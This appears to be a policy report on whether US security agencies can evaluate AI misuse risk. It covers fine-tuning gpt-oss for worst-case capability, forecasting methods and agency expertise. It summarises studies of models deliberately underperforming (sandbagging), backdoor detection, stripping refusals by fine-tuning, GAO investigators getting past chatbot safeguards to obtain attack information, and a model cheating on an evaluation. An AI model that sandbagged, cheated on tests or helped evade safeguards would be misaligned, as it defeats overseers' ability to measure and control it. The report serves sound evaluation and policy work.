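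OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not push gpt-oss to the High threshold, and released it. That conclusion depends on OpenAI having trained the model about as well as any attacker would. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. Their comparison with the Chinese models probably overstates the risk gpt-oss adds, because they did not fine-tune those models and so underestimated what an attacker could already get from them.

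### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the training method. They saw a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11.

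Some of the recommendations in METR (2025) improved the study. METR had asked for further checks on the test of laboratory procedures, and OpenAI replaced a version of the test that had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI also added training data closer to that test, as METR had recommended. When METR asked how OpenAI decides that a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but did not share them.

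In the review, OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and releases the new weights for others to build on.

SecureBio ran its own tests on the fine-tuned model, but no reviewer repeated the training. They could point out missing data or a weak test, but could not show by experiment that a better training run would have produced a more dangerous model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company chose a review because such experiments take infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". OpenAI has some interest in that being true, but the list of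 what the study needed makes it plausible:

- the weights, and enough processors to train a model of this size, at a cost of perhaps several million dollars
- reinforcement learning software that works at that scale, and engineers who know how to set it up
- training tasks that specialists in biology or hacking have chosen or written
- tests that the model has not seen in training, with scores from human experts for comparison (OpenAI recruited 12 scientists with doctorates for one new test)
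- a secure place to keep the result, which may be more dangerous than anything the developer would release

Other large AI companies could repeat the study. UK AISI has fine-tuned models for its own research, though its published work on hidden abilities, described below, involved smaller training jobs. A national government could easily pay for the computing, so money is unlikely to stop a security agency, but the people and software would be harder to get.

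Security agencies may have training data that companies lack. An agency that conducts cyber operations may know of real, undisclosed software flaws of the kind missing from OpenAI's training set, and a weapons laboratory has technical records that no company can see. Hostile states may have similar material, so a company that trains only on the data it can obtain could underestimate what a state could do with the same model.

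### Fine-tuning as a check on a failed test

Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that an evaluator has missed. If a model fails a test, training it on a few correct answers may show that it had the ability all along. To find out how well this works, researchers need models whose true ability they already know.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, prepared models that could do a task but scored poorly under ordinary prompting, then tried to recover the missing performance through training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. If many of the demonstrations were wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. When they had no good demonstrations and could only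 grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked, but it failed when the model's first attempts were too poor to learn from.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the idea on a larger model than those. One team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. A second team of three or four people had to identify which ones these were. After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly.

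Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration nevertheless restored the full performance of both underperforming models, which is what a misuse assessor would want. The team still struggled because some of the honest models also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming. This ambiguity hardly matters when assessing an open-weight model for misuse, because an attacker can do the same training and get the same higher score. It matters more for a closed model, since ordinary users cannot use an ability that appears only after training.

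The demonstration had to come from the right task. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models on other tasks, or only to stop refusing, the missing performance did not return. In a test about weapons, only a specialist may be able to write the correct demonstration, and it may be secret. The machine learning work is modest by comparison, so a security agency with weapons experts and a few competent engineers might do this check better than an AI company.

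That inference rests on a small experiment. Taylor and colleagues used ten models, counting a practice round, and tests with clear right answers. They warn that their models may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that this kind of check cannot show what a large training run would teach a model from scratch, which is what OpenAI had to find out.

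### The open-weight exclusion

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told AI companies at a closed meeting that the government's new voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* attributes this to two people familiar with the discussions, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes it to three. The White House had not published the programme's rules.

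None of these reports gives an official reason. The closest thing to one is in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, which reports remarks by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, at a security conference. He said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that regulation would greatly harm the industry. That is an argument against compulsory rules, but the programme is voluntary.

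The limited ability of open models may be a better explanation. Dahlkamp and colleagues point out that these models do not yet match the best American ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, says that the programme covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills, and that the government might still review an open model if its abilities increased sharply. A voluntary American programme also has little influence over a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

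Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with companies that release open models. Still, there is a good case for testing open-weight models in particular before release. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer add safeguards or withdraw the model if testers find a problem, as it could with a closed model.

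Agencies can still test these models despite the exclusion. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", ExecutiveGov reported. The agency can get an open-weight model by downloading the files. The government mainly loses the chance to examine a model before its public release.

Civilian institutes were already testing open-weight models outside the programme. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, four days before the planned release of its weights. The model completed *The Last Ones*, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six or seven. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's software, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

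Those results put Kimi K3 well behind, but they come from testing the model as Moonshot served it. The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how the company hosted the model, and they don't mention any fine-tuning. Training gpt-oss on hacking added little when OpenAI tried it, but it isn't safe to assume the same would be true of Kimi K3. gpt-oss was held back by its clumsiness on long tasks, and Kimi K3 has less of that problem, since it can sometimes finish a 32-step attack.

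### Running a training job and judging its limit

Several companies now sell fine-tuning as a routine service: a customer uploads examples and gets back a modified model. If it is that easy, agencies may not need rare skills to do it. Some of the evidence supports this. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their gains in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. An agency could not send classified examples to an ordinary commercial service, but competent engineers could run similar software on its own secure computers.

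It is much harder to tell whether a training run was the strongest an adversary could manage. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on hacking tasks and its score barely improves. The agency can't tell from the score alone whether the model has reached its limit or whether the examples were poor, the settings were wrong or the run was too short.

Wallace and colleagues got a result like this in their hacking experiment and looked for other explanations. They trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger one, let it choose between several possible next steps, and gave it more attempts. None of these added more than four percentage points. They also read through its failures and found that the main obstacles had little to do with hacking. Someone who has run many training jobs will know which of these checks to try and what a normal improvement looks like. Even so, METR found gaps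 in OpenAI's plan that OpenAI's own specialists had missed.

The strongest possible fine-tuning run also depends on the adversary. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget, but a hostile state could spend far more. An intelligence agency may know what computers, data and engineers that state has. But estimating how much more dangerous the state could make a particular model requires people who have trained models of that size, and OpenAI says few of them work outside the large AI companies.

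## Who can forecast what the next models will do?

A test result describes an existing model and can be out of date before anyone has acted on it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest hacking model, in April 2026. By June it had newer ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Defences take much longer to build. GCHQ is working on an AI-powered cyber defence system for Britain that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. A law can easily take a year or two to draft, pass and bring into force. The American vetting scheme gives the government at most a month with a model before release, which may be long enough to test the model but not to repair all the software it can break into. An assessor therefore has to estimate what models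 will be able to do by the time the defences are ready.

### Fitting a doubling time

A common method extends the trend in time horizons. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how the institute does this for hacking. It first gives each task a human completion time. For over a third of the tasks it timed experts doing the work, and for the rest it relied on experts' estimates. It then runs each model on the whole set and works out its time horizon at 80 per cent reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. Finally, it takes the models that were the most capable of their day and fits an exponential curve to their horizons over time:

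H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over 12 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, at the first rate and 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9, at the second. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, models would reach eight-hour tasks after 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. A government would plan a defence programme very differently depending on which estimate it believed.

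Both rates were too slow. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so even the faster rate would have put the horizon at only about 40 minutes when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview the following April. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison is rough, because six tasks are few and a single model can lie above or below the curve. But UK AISI also found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, though it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

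The February estimate failed despite no obvious mistake in the fitting. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and UK AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's separate software tasks. The next models still beat the hacking trend. UK AISI says the curve "is not a future prediction". Errors in the doubling time also compound quickly. Over the five years that GCHQ's system may take, a doubling time of 8 months implies growth of about 180 times, while one of 4.7 months implies nearly 7,000 times.

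Anyone with a spreadsheet can fit such a curve, so a security agency should have no trouble with this part of forecasting. Producing reliable data points is harder. UK AISI keeps its token limit low so that it can compare old and new models, although this understates what the new ones can do. Someone also has to notice when a score is meaningless, as METR did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Experience testing many models in a consistent way helps. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years.

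### Combining benchmarks into an index

Time horizons require tasks with known human completion times, and a set of tasks stops being useful once the best models pass nearly all of them. An index gets round this by placing results from many benchmarks on one scale. In a simple version, each model has an ability, a, and each benchmark has a difficulty, b. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

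A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 0 should score 50 per cent on the easy benchmark and 5 per cent on the hard one, while a model with an ability of 3 should score 95 per cent and 50 per cent. If models improve further, their scores on the easy benchmark can barely rise, but their scores on the hard one still can. Models that have taken both tests make it possible to place the two benchmarks on the same scale. The forecaster then extends the trend in ability into the future.

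An index of general ability is useful for assessing misuse only if dangerous skills rise with it. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the idea that they do. According to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, the company said the model's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, without security-specific training. But the same report shows that a particular skill can appear abruptly. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never wrote working exploits on its own in tasks where Mythos Preview did so consistently.

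The formula allows for such a jump. On a task of difficulty 5, a model of ability 1 succeeds about 2 per cent of the time, and a model of ability 8 about 95 per cent. Even if ability rose steadily from 1 to 8, an assessor who watched only that task would have seen almost no progress until late in the rise. To forecast the jump, the assessor needs to know how difficult the dangerous task is on the index's scale, and measuring that takes both security knowledge and some earlier successes.

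### Asking experts and trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The survey puts precise questions to AI scientists, people in industry and policy, economists, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute usually reports each group's median answer, which can hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

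These medians have tended to lag behind benchmark results. The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. These four errors are not independent, because all four results depended on the same general progress in AI. The forecasters also overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

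The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in biology, where it mattered more. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the test of practical virology knowledge. Most participants expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, so an official who relied on the panel would have had five fewer years to prepare than expected. The median expert also thought that a model this good would raise the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

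The lag persisted in later surveys. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. According to a note under the article, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

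Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives panellists' forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest 80 per cent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. At the 4.2-month doubling time that UK AISI had calculated from METR's data, the horizon would reach about 6 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, slightly below the median expert forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

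By contrast, forecasters overestimated what people would manage to do with AI. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2 per cent did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

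A forecaster who corrected for the benchmark errors by expecting faster progress everywhere would have done even worse on this trial. The virologists knew most about the work but were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 per cent for novices with AI, compared with 16 per cent from superforecasters. The groups were small and the models are now old, so the trial doesn't reliably rank virologists against superforecasters. But it does show that forecasting misuse involves more than predicting test scores.

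In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse across the 38 questions than a rule that extended the current trend, and their combined forecasts showed no advantage over it. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-moving subjects and rare events that did not happen. AI progress is neither slow-moving nor a rare event, but the panel's time-horizon forecast suggests that experts may also err by assuming a slowdown too early.

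### What the intelligence agencies contributed

Much of what researchers know about skilled forecasters comes from work that US intelligence agencies funded. In 2010, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, started a programme to make intelligence forecasts more accurate and timely. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* describes the aim as finding better ways to draw out, weight and combine many analysts' judgements, then testing them against real events. From 2011 to 2015, teams of researchers competed to forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, months to a year ahead. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, called the most accurate 2 per cent of its participants each year "superforecasters" and put them in teams.

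One standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who gave the Mathematical Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance would score 0.95, while someone who said 50 per cent would score 0.25. An organisation that scores forecasts regularly can find out whose to trust.

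AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists the factors that correlated with accuracy in the tournament. Past success in the same broad subject comes first, followed by frequent updating of forecasts, time spent thinking and teamwork. Subject knowledge and a one-hour training course also helped. An agency could adopt most of these practices without hiring machine learning researchers.

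*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that Good Judgment Project forecasters and intelligence analysts did about equally well when both used prediction markets. The paper examined the study behind the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with secret information by 30 per cent. The study did not show this, because it compared the analysts' prediction market with the project's best statistical method, which drew on ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. Part of the advantage came from the project's better way of combining forecasts.

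There is still little sign that secret information gave the analysts an advantage, at least on those questions. A commenter on the article, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting, suggests that secrecy might even make forecasts worse, because classified prediction markets have few participants and people tend to give information more weight simply because it is secret.

The IARPA methods probably carry over to AI better than the forecasters do. Scoring forecasts and combining independent judgements should help on any subject, but a new generation of AI models has fewer precedents to learn from than an election or a war. For AI questions, technicalities and colleagues thought that machine learning knowledge might matter more than general forecasting skill, though with only 40 per cent confidence. The 2022 tournament gives this idea some support, since experts found the AI results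 less surprising than superforecasters did.

It is also unclear how far the agencies apply these methods to their own work. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, wrote that US intelligence did not systematically check the accuracy of its estimates. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared intelligence reports with the analysts' prediction market and found that reading the reports did not, on average, make readers more accurate. However, the reports gave few numbers, so the study relied on five analysts to turn the reports' wording into probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, replied that the evidence did not settle whether the reports or the market were more accurate. A separate study gave reason for "cautious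 optimism" about intelligence forecasts, according to an article in Policy Options.

None of this work concerned AI. No American or British agency appears to have published a forecast of AI capability that outsiders could score for accuracy, though the agencies may well make such forecasts in secret.

### Were officials surprised by Claude Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview is the best public test of whether governments foresaw a large jump in AI capability. In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed internal documents that described the model as a step change. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of leading AI and security companies about how to respond if models came to favour attackers. AI Central reports that senior officials called emergency meetings with technology and banking executives after the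 launch. The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model* reports that three congressional committees held or requested briefings within a week, while CAISI was testing the model's hacking skills.

The call shows that senior American officials had only days or weeks of warning. The emergency meetings suggest that they had not prepared for such a model much earlier, although officials might also hold such meetings about something they had expected. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said more directly that government testing showed hacking abilities "advancing much faster than we expected", in a statement carried by longform.social. He was speaking about leading AI systems in general and relying on work by a civilian institute.

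The NSA's expectations are harder to work out. In June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, told a Senate hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". An unnamed official told Finley that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. Warner's wording suggests surprise at the speed, but his account is second-hand and doesn't cover what the agency had forecast. Some specialists also thought that people were exaggerating the jump. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

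### Public trends, unreleased results and foreign programmes

Forecasters can draw on public trends, developers' unreleased results and intelligence about foreign programmes. Small outside groups make serious use of the public trends. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, bases part of its work on METR's time horizons. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had made the earlier forecast only three months before. Forecasts built on public data are evidently not very stable, because new data can change them a great deal.

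Developers know how their models perform before anyone else does. By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it had seen the model write exploits that Opus 4.6 could not. Anyone with those results would have known, without fitting a better curve, that UK AISI's February trend would soon stop holding. Progress can also continue without a new release, as when a later version of Mythos Preview completed both of UK AISI's simulated attacks.

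Private knowledge might also explain why Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the leaders have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful, and the panel's errors on benchmarks do not prove the leaders right about superintelligence. Each company also sees only its own unreleased models.

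Security agencies may know about foreign computing centres, military projects and unpublished models. How much they know is secret, but AI companies also have relevant information. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts to hold 16 million unauthorised exchanges with its models. It accused them of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The evidence came from Anthropic's own records, and AI Central reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun sharing such information with one another.

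Lack of access to unreleased results is probably the main limit on forecasts of the next few months of frontier progress. The models that broke UK AISI's trend came from American companies, so intelligence about foreign laboratories would not have helped. This is one episode, but it suggests that an agency's short-range forecasts suffer more from missing information than from a shortage of people who can fit curves. An agreement with a developer could give the agency access to unreleased results, but it would still need someone who could tell whether they were sound.

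Foreign intelligence matters more for judging what a hostile state could do with a model it has built and never released. Neither public benchmarks nor an American company's test results can settle that. Even complete access to developers would help less with forecasts several years ahead, because the developers have not yet trained those models. A government planning a five-year defence programme would do better to prepare for a range of growth rates in AI capability, and to update the range whenever a new model falls outside it.

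## What machine learning expertise do US security agencies have?

A security agency judging AI models on its own would need people who can elicit a model's best performance, fine-tune it and forecast what its successors will do. American agencies employ many people who work with AI, but the public information about them mostly concerns work other than judging models. Some staff use AI, for instance to sift large collections of intelligence. Others secure it by protecting models from theft and tampering and checking that the systems an agency buys are reliable.

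Experience in either job helps somewhat with elicitation. An analyst who uses a chatbot every day learns to write prompts but has little reason to look for the most dangerous thing it can do. People who secure models have more relevant experience, because they often test a model's defences by attacking them, and getting past refusals is also an early step in a misuse assessment. But a security tester can usually stop once the defences fail, while a misuse assessor still has to find out what the model can do with good tools, a large token budget and perhaps further training.

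### Audits and interviews

Official reports have described a shortage of AI staff for years. In 2021, the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, called the lack of AI talent in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies alarming. That year, *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the department had military and civilian staff with relevant skills but had trouble finding and using them because its branches organised their staff inconsistently. Part of the apparent shortage may therefore have been due to poor record-keeping. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the department still had serious problems identifying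 its AI workforce.

These findings cover a much larger group than the people who test frontier models, and the two from 2021 predate ChatGPT. The Pentagon could not say how many AI specialists it had, let alone how many could elicit a model's capabilities.

GAO's later work on AI has dealt with other subjects, but in spring 2026 its investigators tried to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they obtained usable information about an attack from each platform in less than 12 hours. They used a scenario with an explosive device on two platforms and an attack on the electrical grid on the other two. GAO is an audit office, so many other government bodies could probably get past refusals too. The rest of a misuse assessment is harder. The investigators combined the models' answers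 with outside sources and their own experience, so the test did not isolate how much the models helped (their "uplift"), and GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

The most useful evidence about the agencies' own staff comes from 2025 interviews with current and former officials and outside specialists about whom the government could call on in an AI emergency. Several described a shortage, saying the teams they knew were small and overextended and struggled to recruit and keep people. The government had no full list of AI security specialists with clearances, and agencies often did not know what technical skills other agencies had. One interviewee named CAISI, a civilian institute with just over 20 staff at the time, as the government's leading group for assessing AI.

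Experts in both AI and another field were the hardest to find. One interviewee said the government had strong cybersecurity specialists but few who also understood AI, and that the cyber agencies were acutely short of staff who could manage projects combining the two. The same person said the government was still losing biology talent, though some expertise remained at the Energy Department's laboratories and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

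This fits the machine learning gap well, but the interviews covered only people willing to talk, most of whom would see only part of a secretive system. They were also about emergencies, when the government might suddenly need far more specialists than for routine testing. An agency badly short of people for a crisis could still have enough to test a few models a year.

### The NSA

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, defends the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into adversaries' networks. It has a reputation as one of the world's most capable hacking organisations. The number of machine learning specialists it has is secret, and outsiders have no sound way to estimate it.

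The National Security Agency's best-known AI unit is the AI Security Center. It became the Super Intelligence Security Center after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre helps the operators of national security systems, and the companies that supply the military, adopt AI securely. The NSPM-11 memorandum gave it a related task, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as working with industry to improve the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. That work could include joint testing and research, but its aim is to protect AI from attackers, not to measure how much AI would help them.

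Guidance that the centre issued in October 2026 with CAISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others comes closer to misuse testing. NSA (2026) describes it as ten practices for handling significant actions by an AI agent that its user did not intend, such as breaking into another system during a test or copying sensitive data out of it. The guidance is relevant to elicitation because an evaluator who gives tools to a hacking model and removes its safeguards must also stop it from attacking real computers. But the press release doesn't specify what each agency contributed, and much of the knowledge may have come from CAISI.

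More of the NSA's public statements concern using AI. Its cybersecurity chief predicted that tasks taking days or weeks will go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). According to ExecutiveGov, deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August that the agency had relied on various forms of AI for many years, and he discussed its interest in new models mainly in terms of acquiring and using them.

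The best public hint of skill in elicitation comes from Senator Warner's account of Anthropic's model, which reportedly broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Somebody must have connected the model to those networks, given it tools and let it run long enough to succeed. If NSA staff did this themselves, they have practised much of what a cyber assessment requires, but it isn't clear from public accounts how much Anthropic helped. The episode also doesn't show that the same people could reliably judge whether a model that fails a task is incapable of it, which is harder than showing that a model can do something.

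Staff can only practise on models they can access, and the NSA's access has been unsteady. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a possible supply-chain risk. Key4biz, an Italian news site relaying the New York Times, reported in May 2026 that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had nevertheless authorised the NSA to keep using one of the company's advanced models. The following month, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Elicitation methods go out of date quickly, so people who lose a model for months fall behind those who use it daily, though neither event reflects on the skill of the staff.

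The NSA is also replacing its directorates with five centres, one of them for AI, according to unnamed sources in Matishak (2026), *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. A former official expected all five to be fully working by January 2027, and officials told Matishak that the agency's leaders expected the speed of the change to "break things". The main stated purpose is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. An AI centre with its own chief could bring scattered specialists together, but building tools for analysts might then take up their time. In September it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which includes the AI Security Center.

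Former NSA director Paul Nakasone thinks the agency's overhaul is probably necessary. But he warns that its success depends on how well the agency carries it out and on a workforce under growing retirement pressure (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Retirements could remove people who know how attacks work, which is the kind of knowledge the NSA usually gets credit for.

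### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge laboratories probably have the best mix of weapons knowledge and machine learning skill of any American security bodies. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, Sandia engineers their non-nuclear parts, and Oak Ridge is a large science laboratory with a long history in nuclear materials. Their staff have long trained models for scientific work, and they have very large computers, such as Livermore's El Capitan, which can perform more than a billion billion calculations a second. Los Alamos has a partnership with OpenAI that provides access to the company's o-series reasoning models. Researchers at several laboratories study AI safety, including its connection with chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

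In the 2025 interviews, one participant said that the laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realise and were less short of staff than other parts of government, though they also found recruitment difficult. This is plausible, but it is one person's opinion about the laboratories as a group, and it does not show how that expertise is divided between laboratories such as Livermore and Oak Ridge.

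Some of laboratory scientists' knowledge should carry over to misuse testing. OpenAI's worst-case study needed people who could run a large training job and tell whether it had gone well. A physicist who trains models on thousands of processors has part of that experience, even if the models predict how metals deform. Getting a chatbot to reason through a laboratory protocol takes other skills, such as designing a scaffold and reading transcripts for signs that the model misunderstood the task. A laboratory with a few language model experts could probably teach these skills to its other scientists faster than an agency with no such experts could teach its staff.

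There is little public evidence of how far this has gone. The 2024 White House memorandum ordered the Energy Department to carry out a frontier-model evaluation, which would have given its laboratories good practice in the relevant skills. It is not public whether they completed it or how well they elicited the model's capabilities. The department's work with Anthropic on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions is better known, but it was a joint project, so it is weaker evidence of what the laboratories can do alone.

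### DARPA and IARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the military, and IARPA does the same for the intelligence agencies. Both have programmes that involve attacking or inspecting AI models. DARPA's SABER programme develops ways to assess the security of AI-enabled battlefield systems under realistic conditions. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which was due to finish in 2025, looked for backdoors in AI models. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then does something its owner did not want.

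TrojAI is the closest of these to the fine-tuning problems described earlier. To test a method for detecting backdoors, researchers need models whose backdoors and triggers they already know, much as Greenblatt and colleagues needed models with abilities they had hidden themselves. Somebody who has built and searched such models understands how training changes a model's behaviour and why ordinary tests can miss the change. IARPA planned to follow the programme with work on large language models and cybersecurity, which would be even closer to misuse assessment.

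But DARPA and IARPA mostly pay universities, companies and other laboratories to do the research. Their few programme managers need enough machine learning knowledge to choose projects and judge results. The programmes therefore show that the government can buy advanced research on AI security and that some officials can tell good work from bad, but not that the NSA has a team ready to test the next model. The NSA gains these skills only if it hires the researchers, adopts their tools or keeps them under contract.

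### The Pentagon's AI office and other intelligence bodies

The Pentagon's AI office is well known and has a large budget, but it shows little sign of expertise in misuse testing. Formerly the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes its main work as supporting the Maven Smart System, a data platform, and GenAI.mil. Maven combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations, while GenAI.mil gives military staff access to commercial models. Palantir built Maven, and in July the department gave Accenture an $821 million order for work on the data platform. Running these programmes requires people who can buy, connect and maintain AI systems, and contractors supply some of those skills.

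The office now publishes less about its staff. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website named only two officials and no longer listed other positions. An anonymous source suggested that several senior roles were vacant, and Pentagon spokespeople did not provide a current organisation chart. The office had already lost several leaders and technical staff in 2025.

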